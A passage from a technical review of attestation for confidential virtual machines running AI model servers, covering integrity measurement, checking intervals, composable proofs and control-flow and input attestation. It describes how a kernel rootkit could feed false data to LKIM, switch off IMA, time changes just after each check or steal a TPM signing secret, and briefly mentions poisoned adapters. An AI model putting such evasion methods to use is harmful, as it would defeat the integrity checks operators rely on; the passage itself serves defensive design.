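1. During boot, a program in the initial file system checks the rest of the base software against hashes that the launch digest covers.
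2. A policy enforcer applies each customer's signed policy and uses eBPF to restrict access to protected files.
3. A recorder hashes container images and deployment files, and logs every policy change.
4. When a customer sends a nonce, a reporter selects the records for that workload and signs them. The processor adds a hash of this evidence to a signed hardware report.

As with Meta's attestation agent, the hardware signs evidence that measured software collected, so the customer has to trust that software.

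A request for workload evidence took about 12 milliseconds, of which the hardware report took 5.3. The workload had only 12 small files, totalling 92 KB. The researchers did not test machine-learning workloads, where hashing could take far longer. Their start-up check took 2.63 seconds for a 2,641 MB file system, or about 1 GB per second. At that speed, hashing a 100 GB model would take about 100 seconds, longer than the framework's default interval. Checking the weights once as they load is more practical, but it would not reveal later changes to them in memory.

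Galanou and colleagues also found that IMA slowed the compilation of a Linux kernel by about 5% when one job ran and by 62% when 64 ran at once. The 2019 bare-metal cloud study, which reported no noticeable slowdown, is therefore a poor guide to how IMA performs on a busy shared server. The eBPF alternative from Galanou and colleagues added almost no delay, but it recorded only which source code a job fetched, so it cannot replace IMA's record of files.

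### Protecting the program that measures

The recorder and its eBPF guards depend on the guest's kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel could falsify the evidence. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) treats such attacks as a game in which the attacker can corrupt parts of a machine and later repair them. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts the machine while it is corrupted.

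The test machine filtered email between two networks. For each attestation, it checked the kernel first and then the programs and settings that depend on it. If it hashed a settings file first, a corrupted kernel could supply a good copy of the file, and the attacker could then repair the kernel before the machine checked it. Checking the kernel first leaves the attacker only a few seconds to corrupt it before the next measurement.

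The kernel check used Linux Kernel Integrity Measurement (LKIM), which detected a malicious kernel module in a test. But LKIM obtains its data through the same kernel it is checking, so a rootkit written with LKIM in mind could feed it false data. Thomas and colleagues also showed that a corrupted kernel can switch IMA off, after which an attacker could replace LKIM with a program that always reports success. They excluded attackers who exploit these weaknesses or who can corrupt the machine quickly in response to a check, along with a few other cases, such as attacks on the firmware. With these exclusions, a formal analysis found no remaining way for an attacker to succeed.

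The practical evidence is narrower than the formal result because the kernel test used one ready-made module from Invary's own test kit. Perry Alexander, an author of the paper, is also listed on the MITRE draft as a contributor from Invary. The test is useful, but it is not an independent assessment of the approach.

Thomas and colleagues suggest using AMD's privilege levels to separate LKIM from the kernel. LKIM would run at a level where it can read the kernel's memory but not change it, while software at the highest level would prevent the kernel from accessing LKIM's memory. They have not built this version.

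Thomas and colleagues also avoided some run-time checks by starting a new process for each email, so a process corrupted by a malicious message could not handle the next one. A model server cannot easily do the same, because it would have to reload or share its weights for every request. Their kernel check would not cover the server's long-running process, which would need its own check. They describe such checks as delicate work that depends on the program's source code.

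### How long a change can go unnoticed

Suppose a machine starts a check every T seconds and each check takes c seconds. A lasting change can occur at any moment, so it waits T/2 seconds on average before the machine next measures the affected part. The delay until the verdict is then at most:

average delay = T/2 + c

longest delay = T + c

Thomas and colleagues' checks took 5.48 seconds on average, so c is about 5.5 seconds. With the framework's default interval of 60 seconds between checks, the average delay is 35.5 seconds. If the server receives 20 prompts a second, malicious code could read about 710 of them before the verdict.

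The measurements may miss a temporary change. If the change begins at a random moment and lasts d seconds, where d is less than T, the chance that it is present when the machine measures the affected part is d/T. The table assumes a change that lasts six seconds, and its last column gives the reduction in the number of emails that Thomas and colleagues' machine processed.

| Interval | Average delay | Longest delay | Chance of detecting the six-second change | Reduction in throughput |
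|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 35.5 seconds | 65.5 seconds | 10% | 0.9% |
| 30 seconds | 20.5 seconds | 35.5 seconds | 20% | 1.2% |
| 15 seconds | 13 seconds | 20.5 seconds | 40% | 1.3% |

For the email filter, a 15-second interval between checks seems well worth the small extra overhead. This may not hold for a GPU server, which these tests did not include. The interval also cannot be much shorter than the time a check takes.

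An attacker who knows the schedule can do better than the table suggests by acting just after each measurement. Checking at random times makes this harder. Spina and colleagues also recommend letting the relying party request an extra check at any time.

Checking more often matters less for changes that leave a record. If a plugin loads a compiled library and removes it ten seconds later, IMA's log still has the entry at the next check. Changes to the kernel's memory may leave no entry, so a check can detect them only while they are present.

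Even a brief change can do lasting damage. In Thomas and colleagues' prototype, an attacker whose rootkit controlled the kernel for a few seconds could obtain a secret that authorises use of the TPM's signing key. The attacker could then remove the rootkit and still have false reports signed later. The researchers recommend changing Linux so that the TPM accepts signing requests only from the signing program, without relying on a secret in memory.

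Frequent checks also do not prevent the swap in Li and colleagues' experiment, where somebody replaced a file after the server had verified it. MITRE proposes countering such swaps by tying the image's digest to the encrypted connection. This identifies the image the machine reported, but the program still has to use the same bytes it measured.

### Updating the proof and the reference values

When an operator adds one plugin, measuring every other component again is wasteful. Sun and Evans (2026), in *Composable Attestation*, propose a proof that the machine can extend with the new component alone:

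A(S ∪ {C}) = A(S) ⊕ A({C})

Here S is the set of components already covered, C is the new component, A produces the proof, and ⊕ combines two proofs. Hardware registers can also take in one component at a time, but their final value depends on the order. Sun and Evans want the same set of components to give the same proof regardless of loading order, so a verifier would not need to know whether the plugin or the tokenizer loaded first.

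One of Sun and Evans's constructions uses a Merkle tree, which Meta's log lacks. In a tree of 1,024 components, replacing one component's hash in its existing position requires only ten new hashes above it. Adding a component can change more of the tree, because they suggest sorting the hashes to make the order irrelevant. Suppose the tree pairs A with B and C with D. If a new hash X sorts before A, the pairs become X with A and B with C, and D is left over. Neither old pair remains, so the machine has to rebuild the tree. It can still reuse the component hashes, which saves far more work when one component is a large model.

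Sun and Evans also consider cryptographic accumulators, which represent a set of any size with one fixed-length value. Some versions require extra work to update the evidence for existing members when a new one joins. They did not build or time any of these constructions. Their proof also covers only the components that somebody puts into S, so a plugin that loads unmeasured would be missing from the updated proof too.

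A verifier needs a new reference value for every legitimate update. Under the MITRE draft, any mismatch in the software image is a failure and withdraws trust immediately. An operator therefore has to approve a new plugin's hash before deploying it, accept both versions during the rollout, and then remove the old hash. The service can stop if the operator forgets to approve the new hash, and a flawed old version can keep passing verification if its hash isn't removed.

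Under the draft, the platform's vendor sets the values for the kernel and monitoring software, and customers cannot override them. Customers control the values for their own applications, so a dishonest administrator at a customer's company could approve a harmful plugin but not an altered kernel.

### Recording the path through a program

Some attacks leave every file unchanged. Suppose a program checks a password and then opens a private file. An attacker exploits a memory bug to jump straight to the instruction that opens the file. Hashing the program again gives the same result, because the attacker has run the program's existing code in the wrong order without changing it.

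Control-flow attestation records the path a program takes through its code. A developer or compiler adds instructions that log each branch or hash each block of code that runs. *EXIA*, a paper by Huang, Kao and colleagues presented in February 2026, describes two ways to check the result. A verifier can compare the hash with a database of known paths, or analyse the program to work out whether the recorded path is possible. In the password example, the check would be missing from the recorded path, which would reveal the attack.

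Control-flow attestation can require many recorded runs to learn the correct paths, and detailed records take up a lot of storage. It can also miss attacks that change only data. This is a serious limit for AI, because a poisoned adapter can change a model's answer while the server performs the same sequence of matrix operations. A manipulated agent may also call a tool through a normal path.

Huang and colleagues propose recording a program's inputs instead. Before the program receives anything from outside, a more privileged part of the machine adds it to a running hash:

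Eᵢ = H(Eᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new input and Eᵢ is the updated value. A user who knows all the legitimate inputs can calculate the expected value and compare it with the signed one. If the host secretly supplied an adapter as an input, the two values would differ.

The paper measures this system, EXIA, but does not report the overhead of control-flow attestation. On an emulated RISC-V processor, EXIA added 0.47% to the time needed to train a small GPT-2 model. On an AMD server, it added between about 1% and 18% to the running time of a small image-recognition model, with the largest increase for the smallest batches. Hashing took 1.51 milliseconds per 4 KB of input. At that rate, an adapter the size of Red Hat's 35 MB example would take about 13 seconds, which is acceptable if a server loads one adapter but slow if it loads a new one for every request.

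EXIA also works only when the verifier knows every input. That suits training on a public dataset or a service with a single user. On a shared model server, customers would have to see one another's prompts to calculate the expected value, which would defeat the purpose of running the server in a CVM.
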